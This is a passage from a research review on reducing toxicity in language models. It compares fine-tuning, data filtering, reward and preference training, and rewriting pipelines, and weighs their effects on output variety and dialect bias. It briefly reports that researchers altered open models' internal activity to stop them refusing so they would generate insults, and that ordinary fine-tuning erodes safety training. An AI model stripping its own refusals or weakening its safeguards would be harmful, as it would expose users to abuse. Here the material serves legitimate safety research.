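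The Reddit-trained model might still be "safer" in a narrower sense, since a few vicious outputs among many mild ones may barely raise the mean. Churina and Jaidka observe that the model trained on both platforms produced hateful content while the Reddit-trained model avoided it. In their examples, the mixed model accuses several users of being paid Russian bots, and the Reddit-trained model complains that some people are "a touchy bunch". However, a higher share of extreme outputs would usually widen the spread of toxicity scores, and the spread was slightly smaller for the mixed model (0.153) than for the Reddit-trained one (0.160). Counting the outputs above a toxicity threshold would be a better test than comparing means or two examples.

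The Reddit-trained model scored higher than the mixed model on all four desirable qualities, by between 0.08 for respect and 0.146 for curiosity. But human Reddit posts also scored higher than the mixed human posts on all four. Compared with human Reddit posts, the Reddit-trained model scored lower on respect, compassion and affinity, and higher only on curiosity.

Perspective also scores particular kinds of toxicity. According to the early version, most of these scores rose in the fine-tuned models, and the only notable falls were in attacks on the author of a post or on other commenters. Both abstracts attribute the reduction in personal attacks to prompting. That reduction would help anyone running a forum, since insults to another participant are probably more likely to end a conversation than swearing about a politician.

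### Whether it is more rigid

Neither version of Churina and Jaidka's paper reports distinct-*n*, embedding distance or any other measure of how much the outputs differ from one another, so "rigid" has to rest on indirect evidence.

The spread of the Perspective scores offers some. If a model wrote every argument in the same tone, its scores for respect or compassion would cluster tightly around their mean. These are the standard deviations for the Reddit set:

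| Score | Human posts | Reddit-trained model | Few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.185 |
| Compassion | 0.220 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| Curiosity | 0.202 | 0.178 | 0.022 |
| Affinity | 0.242 | 0.286 | 0.266 |
| Toxicity | 0.140 | 0.160 | 0.064 |

The Reddit-trained model's arguments varied more than the human posts on four of the five scores, and slightly less on the fifth, curiosity. This rules out the simplest form of rigidity, in which every argument has the same tone. It does not prove that the model was flexible, because texts with widely spread scores can still share a template.

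With few-shot prompting, by contrast, nearly every argument sounded equally inquisitive. Curiosity scores averaged 0.939 with a standard deviation of 0.022, about a ninth of the human figure. The high average limits how much the scores can vary, but it doesn't fully explain so small a spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores with mean $m$ can have a standard deviation as high as $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.24 here.

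The prompt included two styles, one based on questions and the other on facts and evidence. The question style would explain high curiosity in the outputs that used it. If the average covers both styles, as the description of the experiment suggests, the model also wrote its factual arguments in an inquiring manner. One printed example is a question about the worst outcome for the country if certain investigations came to nothing. A person arguing for the investigations would more likely say why they matter.

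Prompting also removed most of the difference between the two platforms. Human Reddit posts scored 0.698 for curiosity and human tweets 0.318. With few-shot prompting, the model's Reddit arguments scored 0.939 and its tweets 0.910, although the prompt named the platform to imitate and included examples from it. The gap between the platforms shrank from 0.201 to 0.037 for respect, from 0.341 to 0.078 for compassion, and from 0.301 to 0.044 for affinity.

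This is the experiment's best evidence of uniformity, and it comes from the prompted model that was not fine-tuned on political posts, which was also the least toxic. Low toxicity and uniformity therefore did occur together, but not in the way the later abstract suggests. Arguments became less toxic and more alike in tone when GPT-3.5 wrote in its usual assistant style, and training on real posts reversed both changes.

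The politeness instruction may have added to the effect. Churina and Jaidka found that outputs under this instruction were long, overly polite and unlike anything in the human posts. One proposes that everyone "share ideas on how we can all work together" towards more accountable government, then ends with hashtags including #sheisacrook and #voteheroutnow, which probably came from the key phrases of the original tweet. The instruction changed the tone and left the accusation in place, but the model no longer gave reasons for it.

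The prompted model's toxicity on the combined set was nearly the same without few-shot examples (0.072) as with them (0.073), so the examples were not what made it polite. Most of the difference from human posts must come from either the tone instruction or OpenAI's own post-training, and we can't tell which from the published averages.

### Counting the moves

Churina and Jaidka also used a language model to label argument moves, with categories from an older collection of annotated discussions among Wikipedia editors. Alignment moves express agreement or disagreement with someone. Authority moves give a reason to believe the speaker, such as a credential, personal experience, an outside source, a forum's rules or what society expects.

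The early version gives the counts for arguments based on the Twitter data. The last two rows are calculated from them, with the effective number of moves defined as before:

| Move | Human | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 12 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Disagreement | 12 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Outside source | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Forum rules | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Social expectations | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
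| Total | 52 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Effective number | 4.9 | – | 4.5 | 4.0 |

People made about three times as many rhetorical moves (such as agreeing, disagreeing or citing something) as either the few-shot or the fine-tuned model. The range of moves differed much less, and when the few-shot model did make moves, they were nearly as varied as people's. Most of the shortfall is therefore in the number of moves, though Churina and Jaidka treat it as a lack of rhetorical diversity. An argument with none of these moves is thin, which is a different problem from repeating the same move every time.

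GPT-3.5 made no recognisable moves without examples in the prompt, but a few examples were enough for it to make all five types, with no increase in average toxicity. If that held up in a larger sample, it would mean that GPT-3.5 could still make the moves but its default manner suppressed them. Churina and Jaidka note that some few-shot outputs contained hateful language, so the examples may have restored some abuse along with the moves.

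These counts are too small to rank the models. If the labeller had classed two of the fine-tuned model's outside sources as social expectations, that model's effective number would have risen from 4.0 to 4.8, above the few-shot model's. The lack of any moves in the zero-shot outputs is also a little suspicious, since half the prompts asked for evidence. The labelling model may have missed moves in the formal prose that GPT-3.5 writes by default.

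The later version adds separate counts for the Reddit-trained and Twitter-trained models in an appendix. These counts give an effective number of authority moves of about 3.4 for the Reddit-trained model and 2.1 for the Twitter-trained one. The Reddit-trained model, which the abstract calls rigid, therefore used the wider range.

The table in the body of the later version gives different counts, and its columns appear shifted relative to the appendix table. The evidence on moves contradicts the abstract if the appendix is correct, but the comparison could change if the body table is correct. The early version criticises the Reddit-trained model for lacking authority moves but prints counts only for Twitter, so it does not resolve the conflict.

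### Reddit and Twitter differ in more than abuse

The difference in abuse between the two platforms is small, although Churina and Jaidka present them as a contrast between high and low incivility. Among posts labelled as offering a justification, 20.6% of the tweets and 14.8% of the Reddit posts were uncivil. The mean toxicity scores were closer, at 0.194 for Twitter and 0.180 for Reddit, an effect of less than 0.1.

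The platforms differed much more in respect, curiosity and compassion. Human Reddit posts scored higher than tweets on all three, with effect sizes of 1.1 for respect and about 1.6 for both curiosity and compassion. Differences between a Reddit-trained model and a Twitter-trained one are more likely to come from these gaps than from a few percentage points of incivility.

Much of the Reddit material's style comes from its forum, Change My View. *Persuasive language*, a linguistic study of the forum, found that its community values factual argument and writes fairly formally. Persuasive and unpersuasive posts had similar vocabulary, sentence structure and use of devices such as questions and imperatives. Training on such posts could by itself make a model's writing uniform.

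The forum's moderation may also deter people who enjoy hostile argument from joining. Its members write to someone who has offered to reconsider an opinion. The tweets address members of Congress, who will probably never answer, and a writer who expects no answer has less reason to concede a point or ask a real question.

Length matters too, because a long post has room for more argumentative moves than a short one. Churina and Jaidka report average lengths of 600 words for Reddit and 117 words for Twitter. These cannot both be right, because Twitter allowed at most 280 characters in that period, or about fifty words. The Twitter figure would make sense as a character count. If both figures are in characters, the Reddit posts are still five times as long, which could by itself explain why a Reddit-trained model uses more kinds of authority. It would also mean that Perspective's 501-character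 limit cut off only the end of a typical Reddit post rather than most of it.

A better test would keep the platform constant and remove only the uncivil posts. The filtered set comes closest, but the filter removed only 1,557 of the 25,527 posts, or 6%. By the paper's percentages, about 2,600 of the posts with a justification were uncivil. If those percentages describe the same posts, the filter missed at least a thousand uncivil ones. Churina and Jaidka acknowledge that inaccurate detection made a clean set hard to produce.

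More importantly, neither version reports results for a model fine-tuned on the filtered set. The early version uses it only for prompting. The zero-shot and few-shot outputs scored 0.066 and 0.076 for toxicity with the filtered set, and 0.072 and 0.073 with the unfiltered one. Churina and Jaidka infer from this that cleaning the data by hand has limited potential. But the scores show only that GPT-3.5's outputs have low toxicity whether or not the key phrases and examples in its prompts come from a set with 6% of the posts removed. The same paper later recommends fine-tuning on cleaned data, which its results do not test.

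### Fine-tuning and earlier safety training

OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to be inoffensive before Churina and Jaidka fine-tuned it. In their experiment, fine-tuning on comparatively civil Reddit posts raised the model's mean toxicity from 0.064, under few-shot prompting, to 0.210.

Hawkins and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning can disturb earlier safety training even when the new data are not designed to cause harm. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, they studied three families of open models: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi. They first examined how much the developers' post-training had reduced toxicity. They then fine-tuned the models a little further using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Even this small amount of fine-tuning significantly altered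 the reductions in toxicity that the developers had achieved.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) call the same problem a critical failure because so many ordinary users now fine-tune models for their own purposes. Someone who trains a model on customer emails or legal summaries doesn't intend to make it less safe and may never check whether they have.

Two explanations could account for the rise in toxicity in Churina and Jaidka's experiment. The model might have imitated the toxicity in the Reddit posts, or the additional training might have weakened OpenAI's safeguards regardless of what the posts contained. Imitation alone would bring a model to about the toxicity level of its training data, and both models ended up near that level. The Reddit-trained model finished 0.030 above its source, and the one trained on both platforms finished 0.011 below. The weakening of the safeguards may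 explain why they gave way so easily, but it isn't needed to explain the final scores.

A control that fine-tunes GPT-3.5 on the same number of harmless, non-political texts and then gives it the political prompts could separate the explanations, because any rise in toxicity would have to come from erosion of its safety training. Hawkins and colleagues' work is closer to this design, but they measured toxicity and not the variety of arguments. No one has tested whether a little harmless fine-tuning also makes an assistant's political writing less uniform. If it does, a developer might recover some variety without training on abuse, but the same change in the weights could equally increase both variety and toxicity.

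### Bias, variance and the advice to designers

Churina and Jaidka explain the trade-off they see in terms of bias and variance. In machine learning, a model with high bias makes the same systematic errors whatever examples it receives, usually because it has learned too simple a pattern. A model with high variance follows its training examples so closely that a different sample would have produced a noticeably different model. In political argument, a model trained on one orderly forum would give steady but narrow results, while one trained on a noisy mixture would pick up more of the range of real debate, along with its abuse.

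The idea is reasonable, and the scores fit part of it. The Reddit-trained model's outputs were less spread out on respect, compassion and curiosity than those of the model trained on both platforms. On compassion and curiosity, human Reddit posts were also less spread out than the mix of posts from both platforms, so each model may simply have reproduced the spread of its training data. But the spread of one model's outputs is different from variance in the statistical sense, which is how much models trained on different samples from the same forum would differ. The paper can't measure that because it reports only one model for each training set.

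In the early version, Churina and Jaidka also advise people who build tools for online discussion. They recommend few-shot prompting for moderation tools, which need reliably inoffensive text, and fine-tuning on curated posts for assistants that have to match the style of one platform. Users could switch between the two approaches or choose a preset tone such as "respectful debate". They also suggest using a model to write posts and polls that start conversations, because the prompted outputs scored high on curiosity.

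Most of this advice is sensible if judged only by the toxicity scores. The last suggestion carries the greatest risk of uniformity. A single inquisitive post may well start a good conversation, but the curiosity scores had almost no spread, so a forum that relied on such posts would get the same kind of opening every day. The recommendation to fine-tune on curated data also needs a warning, since the Reddit-trained model was more than three times as toxic as the prompted one. A developer who follows it should measure toxicity again after training, even if the training posts look clean.

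In *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for human posts that were highly controversial but did not attract toxic replies. They found some even among political posts, which generally draw more toxic responses. The resilient posts tended to express gratitude and hedge their claims. This is a correlation, and people who hedge may differ from others in ways that also affect the replies. Still, these writers kept a contentious position while expressing it more gently, whereas GPT-3.5 tended to give up the position when instructed to be polite. Instructing a model to hedge and thank the other person while still defending a stated view might therefore work better than telling it to be positive and constructive.

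All these results come from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Churina and Jaidka chose it for its low cost and acknowledge that newer models might behave differently. Later work on political fine-tuning has pursued other goals. *Towards improved political discourse quality using AI agents* (2026), for example, fine-tunes models on posts about political commemorations to analyse the discussion and to steer what the models write. Repeating the original comparison on a current open model would be cheap. Researchers could train one copy on all the Change My View posts, another on only the civil posts, and a third on a random sample the same size as the civil set. Any difference in variety between the second and third copies would come from removing incivility, not from the platform or the amount of data.

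## Training on text with the toxicity filtered out or rewritten

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues tested whether further training on inoffensive web text would make a model less toxic. They used a small version of GPT-2 and about 150,000 documents with low Perspective scores. The documents came from an open copy of the collection that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, so the general style stayed much the same, unlike in Churina and Jaidka's comparison of Reddit with Twitter. They also trained another copy of the model on toxic documents from the same collection, and tried blocking a list of swearwords and slurs in the original model's output.

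These are the chances of at least one toxic text in 25:

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Blocked words | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Training on non-toxic text roughly halved the figure for harmless prompts. Training on toxic text raised it, so the documents' content mattered, not just the extra training. The blocklist had little effect, which suggests that most of what Perspective flagged did not depend on a short list of words.

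Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Large in *DExperts*. They trained the model on the least toxic 2% of documents, generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and calculated distinct-*n* among the 25 to measure variety. Toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.360, while distinct-2 and distinct-3 both fell from 0.85 to 0.84. Filtering therefore made the model less toxic with almost no increase in repeated wording, at least in very short texts. The scores don't measure argument moves, and few of the prompts would have called for an argument.

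Fine-tuning on civil comments reduced toxicity less than fine-tuning on inoffensive web pages did. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. Toxicity probability fell only to 0.464, and distinct-2 was 0.86. The reduction might have been smaller because inoffensive comments often concern the same contentious subjects as abusive ones.

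### Filtering compared with reward and preference training

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists filtering alongside ten other ways to detoxify GPT-2 Large. In its table, filtering seems to increase toxicity. The model trained on filtered text has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.428, compared with 0.385 for the original model.

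But these two scores come from different years. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, contains nearly the same table and gives the origin of each row. The group itself ran plain GPT-2, its own method and a form of preference training. It copied the filtering row from *DExperts* and two rows on reward-based training from *Quark* (2022). In both papers, plain GPT-2 scores 0.527.

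GPT-2's own output had probably changed little in the meantime. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, was 25.45 in *DExperts* and 25.57 in *TRACE Back from the Future*. A change in Perspective is the more likely cause, since Pozzobon and colleagues found that the classifier rated far fewer texts as toxic by 2023 than it had in 2020.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also report in their introduction that their method reduced "average toxicity" from 0.254 to 0.015, but those figures are toxicity probabilities, not averages.

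Pairing each method with the baseline from its own source gives a fairer comparison:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on filtered text | 0.527 → 0.428 | 0.520 → 0.360 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
| PPO (reward training) | 0.527 → 0.218 | 0.520 → 0.044 | 0.85 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
| Quark (reward training) | 0.527 → 0.196 | 0.520 → 0.035 | 0.85 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
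| DPO (preference training) | 0.385 → 0.180 | 0.254 → 0.026 | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.86 → 0.78 |

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, here rewards continuations that Perspective rates as less toxic. Quark sorts the model's continuations into five groups by toxicity and trains the model on all five, with a label for each group. When someone uses the model, the program supplies the label of the least toxic group. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of texts, here with the less toxic text marked as preferred.

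The PPO and Quark rows are still not perfectly matched, because the Quark team scored its own outputs in 2022 but copied the GPT-2 baseline from *DExperts*. Changes in Perspective's scoring over time cannot explain most of the improvement, though, since even the more lenient classifier used for the DPO row gave plain GPT-2 a toxicity probability of 0.254. A bigger concern is that Perspective supplied both the training reward and the final score. People who compared single continuations rated Quark's as less toxic in 21% of cases and GPT-2's in 7%. This supports the direction of the result, but the difference looks less dramatic.

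Quark reduced toxicity more than DPO did and lost less variety. It reduced expected maximum toxicity by 63% and distinct-2 by 6%, while DPO reduced them by 53% and 13%. A variant of Quark suggests that the choice of training texts strongly affects variety. When the researchers trained only on the least toxic of the five groups, expected maximum toxicity on their validation prompts fell from 0.194 to 0.115, but distinct-2 fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in that group. Training on the more toxic groups as well, with labels, avoided most of the repetition.

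Perplexity is misleading for these methods. *TRACE Back from the Future* crosses out the scores for PPO (14.27) and Quark (12.47) as signs of unnatural repetition, because they are far below its own score of 25.57 for plain GPT-2. But the *Quark* table lists plain GPT-2 at 11.31, so both methods raised perplexity slightly.

The evidence of repetition is stronger for DPO. *TRACE Back from the Future* reports that the entropy of the model's continuations fell from 52.06 to 39.52 with DPO. If the researchers used natural logarithms and every continuation had 20 tokens, the model had about half as many effective choices at each step. On Google's Gemma-2B, distinct-2 also fell, from 0.86 to 0.74. Some of DPO's lower toxicity may come from this repetition, which lowers worst-case scores.

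The group's own method, TRACE, does not change the model's weights. While the model writes, a simpler statistical model estimates how likely each possible next token is to lead to toxic text, and TRACE makes the risky ones less likely. Toxicity probability fell to 0.026, the same as with DPO, but distinct-2 stayed at 0.87 and entropy at about 52. Low toxicity therefore did not require repetitive wording, and the loss of variety under DPO must have come from how training changed the model.

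### What filters remove besides abuse

Distinct-*n* could stay level even if a model stopped writing in a whole dialect, as long as its remaining output was varied. Two studies from 2021 tested for this by measuring how well detoxified models predicted text that people had written. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the usual measures are

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\text{loss}}$$

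Both measures rise when the model gives the text a lower probability. A model will rarely write in a dialect it gives very low probability, so these measures show which kinds of text it can still produce, though they do not directly measure how varied its output is.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium. One fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments, two steered it as it generated text, and the last generated ten outputs and kept the least toxic. The researchers then took non-toxic tweets in African American English and their equivalents in white-aligned English, so the dialect changed but the content didn't. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

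Perplexity rose on all the non-toxic tweets, but disproportionately on African American English and on identity mentions. With one steering method, it grew 2.1-fold on white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on the identity mentions. Stronger settings widened the gap. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of the other steering method.

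Xu and colleagues also gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of plain GPT-2. Continuations of African American English got worse ratings for fluency, style and relevance. The biggest difference was in relevance, because all the detoxified models tended to change the subject. The researchers trace this to the toxicity labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity.

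Some of the damage may have come from the change of platform, since the training data were comments and the test data were tweets. But this change would not easily explain why results for the same tweets were worse in one dialect than in the other.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested filtering before training instead of afterwards. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights from scratch on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then trained three more models on versions of C4 that excluded documents with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05.

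| Documents kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Loss on least toxic documents | Loss on most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 57% | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 22% | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter achieved more than half of the total reduction in toxicity and barely affected how the model handled inoffensive text. Keeping 22% of the documents instead of 57% lowered toxicity probability by only another 0.03 and caused most of the damage to inoffensive text. With the strictest filter, the typical probability of each token fell by 16% in the least toxic documents and by 59% in the most toxic ones. A developer who cares about variety therefore has good reason to stop at a mild filter.

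Human raters found that even the strictest filter had little effect on how comprehensible or grammatical the model's output was. But the filter increased loss more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on the African American English tweets (5.53 against 4.77), probably because the dialect makes up only 0.07% of the documents in C4. The effect is clearer for gender, because the unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering its loss was higher on the sentences about women.

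Some of this damage could come from having less data, which might affect rare dialects most. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents would help separate this effect from that of the filtering.

Welbl and colleagues also found that the toxicity scores became less reliable as detoxification got stronger. After the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the outputs with very high Perspective scores to be harmless. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further could teach the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

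Loss can also hide a severe bias. Suppose a developer filters a model's finished outputs instead of its training data, and the filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Welbl and colleagues prove that the loss on a text of $n$ tokens then rises by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If the filter blocked 99 of every 100 texts about women and nothing else, the loss on a 100-token text about a woman would rise by at most $\ln(100)/100$, or about 0.05. This is less than a third of the rise the strictest data filter caused on inoffensive documents, yet the model's readers would almost never see a text about a woman. A small change in loss is therefore weak evidence that a filter has preserved variety, so researchers also have to count what the model writes.

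Scoring tools are still biased against African American English, although models and filters have changed a great deal since 2021. Hartmann and colleagues report the bias in Perspective, and Mire and colleagues found it in reward models, so preference training could cause the same loss even without a data filter.

### Rewriting abusive text

A developer could rewrite abusive text instead of deleting it, to try to remove the insult but keep the point. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for doing this and tests it on hateful statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion.

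The pipeline starts by prompting an open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to turn harmful content into content that "conforms to human values". The prompt includes a one-line example in which "a terrible fact" becomes "a bad fact".

While Qwen writes, the pipeline suppresses words that are typical of abuse. The researchers first fine-tune a smaller model on the hateful statements, so that it becomes good at predicting them. At each step, the program measures the distance $\delta$ between the two models' predictions for the next token and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

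$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

It then looks at the tokens that the toxic model considers more likely than Qwen does, and selects those with the largest differences. The number it can select is $\alpha$ times the size of the vocabulary, up to a limit of half the vocabulary. For each selected token $i$, it lowers Qwen's score:

$$s'_i=s_i^{\text{Qwen}}-\alpha\left|s_i^{\text{toxic}}\right|$$

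When the two models nearly agree, the program barely restricts Qwen's output. A distance of 0.1 gives a strength of 0.09, so the program can penalise up to 9% of the vocabulary, but only lightly. A distance of 1 gives a strength of 0.41.

Finally, the pipeline produces 18 rewrites of each statement, three at each of six temperatures, and chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)+\tfrac{1}{2}s$$

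Here $t$ is the rewrite's toxicity according to the open classifier Detoxify, and $s$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the rewrite and the original. A bland rewrite with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.70 would score 0.825, higher than the 0.80 for a more faithful rewrite with a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.90.

Shao and colleagues present the method as a way to clean data before pretraining, but they tested it on models that were already pretrained. They fine-tuned each model on just 640 rewritten statements, then prompted it with hateful statements from another dataset and sampled 25 continuations of each.

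| Model | Toxicity probability | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.43 → 0.22 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 0.41 → 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 0.42 → 0.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 0.43 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 → 0.20 | 0.40 → 0.25 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.55 → 0.20 | 0.41 → 0.24 |

GPT2-XL's score fell from 0.54 to 0.18. This is a larger reduction than the abstract suggests, because the abstract compares 0.18 with 0.42, the score of the best rival methods. One reason for caution is that Detoxify both helped choose the training texts and scored the finished models.

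All six models lost between 38% and 51% of their distinct-2 score. This is one of the clearest cases of toxicity and variety falling together, although the score measures variety in wording, not in argument moves. GPT2-XL's accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed, from 31.8% to 30.8%, so a developer who checked only knowledge and toxicity would have missed the loss of variety.

For GPT2-XL, the researchers also tested parts of the pipeline separately:

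| Training text | Toxicity probability | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Rewrites from the prompt alone | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Prompt and suppression of abusive words | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Full pipeline | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The prompt alone removed most of the variety but hardly reduced toxicity. Suppressing abusive words as well nearly halved toxicity, with very little further loss of variety. This suggests that GPT2-XL became repetitive mainly because it trained on a small set of texts in another model's style, not because the abuse was gone. The larger models are less informative about the cause. In LLaMA2-7B, prompted rewrites reduced both toxicity probability, from 0.59 to 0.25, and distinct-2, from 0.41 to 0.23.

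Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on the 640 original hateful statements would be a useful control. If distinct-2 also fell, the small training set would be at least partly responsible. *UniDetox* (2025), which describes one of the rival methods, includes a related control for toxicity, in which fine-tuning other models on ordinary, undetoxified text sampled from GPT2-XL also made them less toxic. Some of the drop in toxicity in Shao and colleagues' models may likewise have come simply from training on machine-written text.

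Rewriting also sometimes changed the point of a text or failed to remove the abuse. In one of the paper's examples, a crude complaint about foreigners becomes "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on," which reverses its meaning. In another, the pipeline replaces an antisemitic slur but keeps the conspiracy theory, producing "the Jews have taken control". A threat to stab a Muslim family becomes a wish to "intervene harshly". In Rossini's terms, the pipeline removed incivility more reliably than intolerance.

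### Whether the models became repetitive

Shao and colleagues conclude that their training does not cause mode collapse, where a model produces only a few kinds of output. They attribute the lower distinct-*n* scores to "more moderate vocabulary". Their evidence is an analysis of GPT2-XL's output lengths, a search for stock phrases and a count of toxic words.

On the main set of prompts, average output length fell from 17.9 to 16.4 tokens. The share of empty outputs rose from 1.1% to 1.7%, and the share with one to ten tokens rose from 3.4% to 7.4%. Most outputs were still of normal length, so the model had not collapsed into producing empty text. But length is a poor test of variety, because a model can write the same full-length sentence every time. The drop in length also doesn't explain the lower distinct-2 score, since shorter texts usually score higher.

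The search for stock phrases such as "as an AI" and "unable to answer" found no refusals, which is reassuring because the rewriting model could easily have inserted some into the training data. But the search could not detect other kinds of repetition. In the printed examples, the fine-tuned models tend to complete a hostile prompt with a mild qualification, such as "if necessary" or "according to this perspective", and the search would not flag a model that did this for every prompt.

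The vocabulary explanation accounts for only a small part of the drop in distinct-1. Words on the researchers' toxic list fell from 37.9 to 22.6 per thousand tokens, a decrease of about 15. Distinct-1 fell from 0.26 to 0.16, or about 100 fewer different words per thousand. Even if every missing toxic word had been different and every replacement a repeat, this would explain only about 15 of the 100. The list has only 50 entries, so the loss of rarer insults that aren't on it could explain somewhat more.

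The list is also a problem because the researchers built it from the most characteristic words in the hateful statements, so it includes "think", "good" and "love", as well as "black", "gay" and "jews". Part of the apparent reduction in toxic words could come from the model mentioning minorities less often, the side effect that Welbl and colleagues warned about.

The rewritten training texts were not more repetitive than the originals. Distinct-2 rose slightly, from 0.380 to 0.389, and average length rose from 34.0 to 35.6. The variety of a cleaned dataset is therefore not enough to predict the variety of a model trained on it. The dataset's score also covers statements on many subjects, while the model's score covers 25 continuations of one prompt. The model may have learned a narrow way of responding that is hard to see in a collection where every statement has a different subject.

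The claim that there was no mode collapse therefore lacks good support, though the evidence rules out the most extreme forms of collapse. A better test would measure how much the 25 continuations of each prompt differ in meaning. Shao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that strong detoxification can make outputs template-like and weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetorical expression. They did not measure any of these effects, and they had no systematic human evaluation.

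### Learning from machine-written insults

Rewriting systems often learn from pairs of abusive and neutral sentences, which are expensive and unpleasant for people to write. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested whether language models could write the abusive sentences instead. They altered the internal activity of several open models to stop them from refusing, and had them turn neutral sentences into abusive ones. They then trained a smaller model, BART, to turn the abusive sentences back into neutral ones, and tested it on abusive sentences written by people.

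BART did best when trained on insults written by people, scoring 0.481 on a combined measure of non-toxicity, preserved meaning and fluency. When trained on machine-written toxic versions of the same neutral sentences, it scored between 0.428 and 0.459. When trained on machine-written abuse based on negative film reviews, it scored between 0.322 and 0.362, mainly because its rewrites preserved less of the original meaning. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, also chose the version trained on human data in 51% to 62% of the comparisons that were not ties.

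Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the synthetic insults. The human data contained 390 different insults, while the synthetic sets contained 293 to 386. The model Qwen3-32B used one swearword 15,413 times, while the most common swearword in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

Their own figures only weakly support this explanation. Among the five synthetic sets based on the same neutral sentences, the number of different insults had almost no correlation with BART's score. BART scored 0.451 with the set that had the fewest, 293, and 0.434 with one that had 342. Reliance on a favourite insult doesn't predict the results either. The top word made up 56% of all uses of the five most common insults in Qwen3-32B's data, 42% in the human data and 41% in the data from the smaller Llama 3 model, yet BART did better with Qwen's data than with Llama's. Human insults clearly made better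 training material, but this may be because of how people use them in a sentence rather than how many they know.

These models wrote deliberately abusive text, yet some still overused a particular phrase. Together with the loss of variety from prompted rewriting in GPT2-XL, this makes it harder to blame repetitive output on politeness alone. Language models can produce monotonous text whether it is polite or abusive, so a developer who replaces abusive human text with polite machine-written text changes both its tone and its source.

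## Keeping toxic text in pretraining and suppressing it later

A developer could leave abusive text in the pretraining data and suppress toxicity after the model has learned from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene language, to the training data of small models. These models were more toxic than models trained only on clean text, but their toxicity was easier to suppress. Suppression could then be lighter, which might do less damage to sarcasm, anger and other styles that often accompany abuse. The experiment did not measure variety, though, so any benefit to political argument is an inference.

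### How concepts become entangled

As a model reads, it turns the text into activations, long lists of numbers that it uses to predict the next token. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length 1, then

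$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\left|v_i\cdot v_j\right|$$

An entanglement of 0 means that the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it shares a line with another concept.

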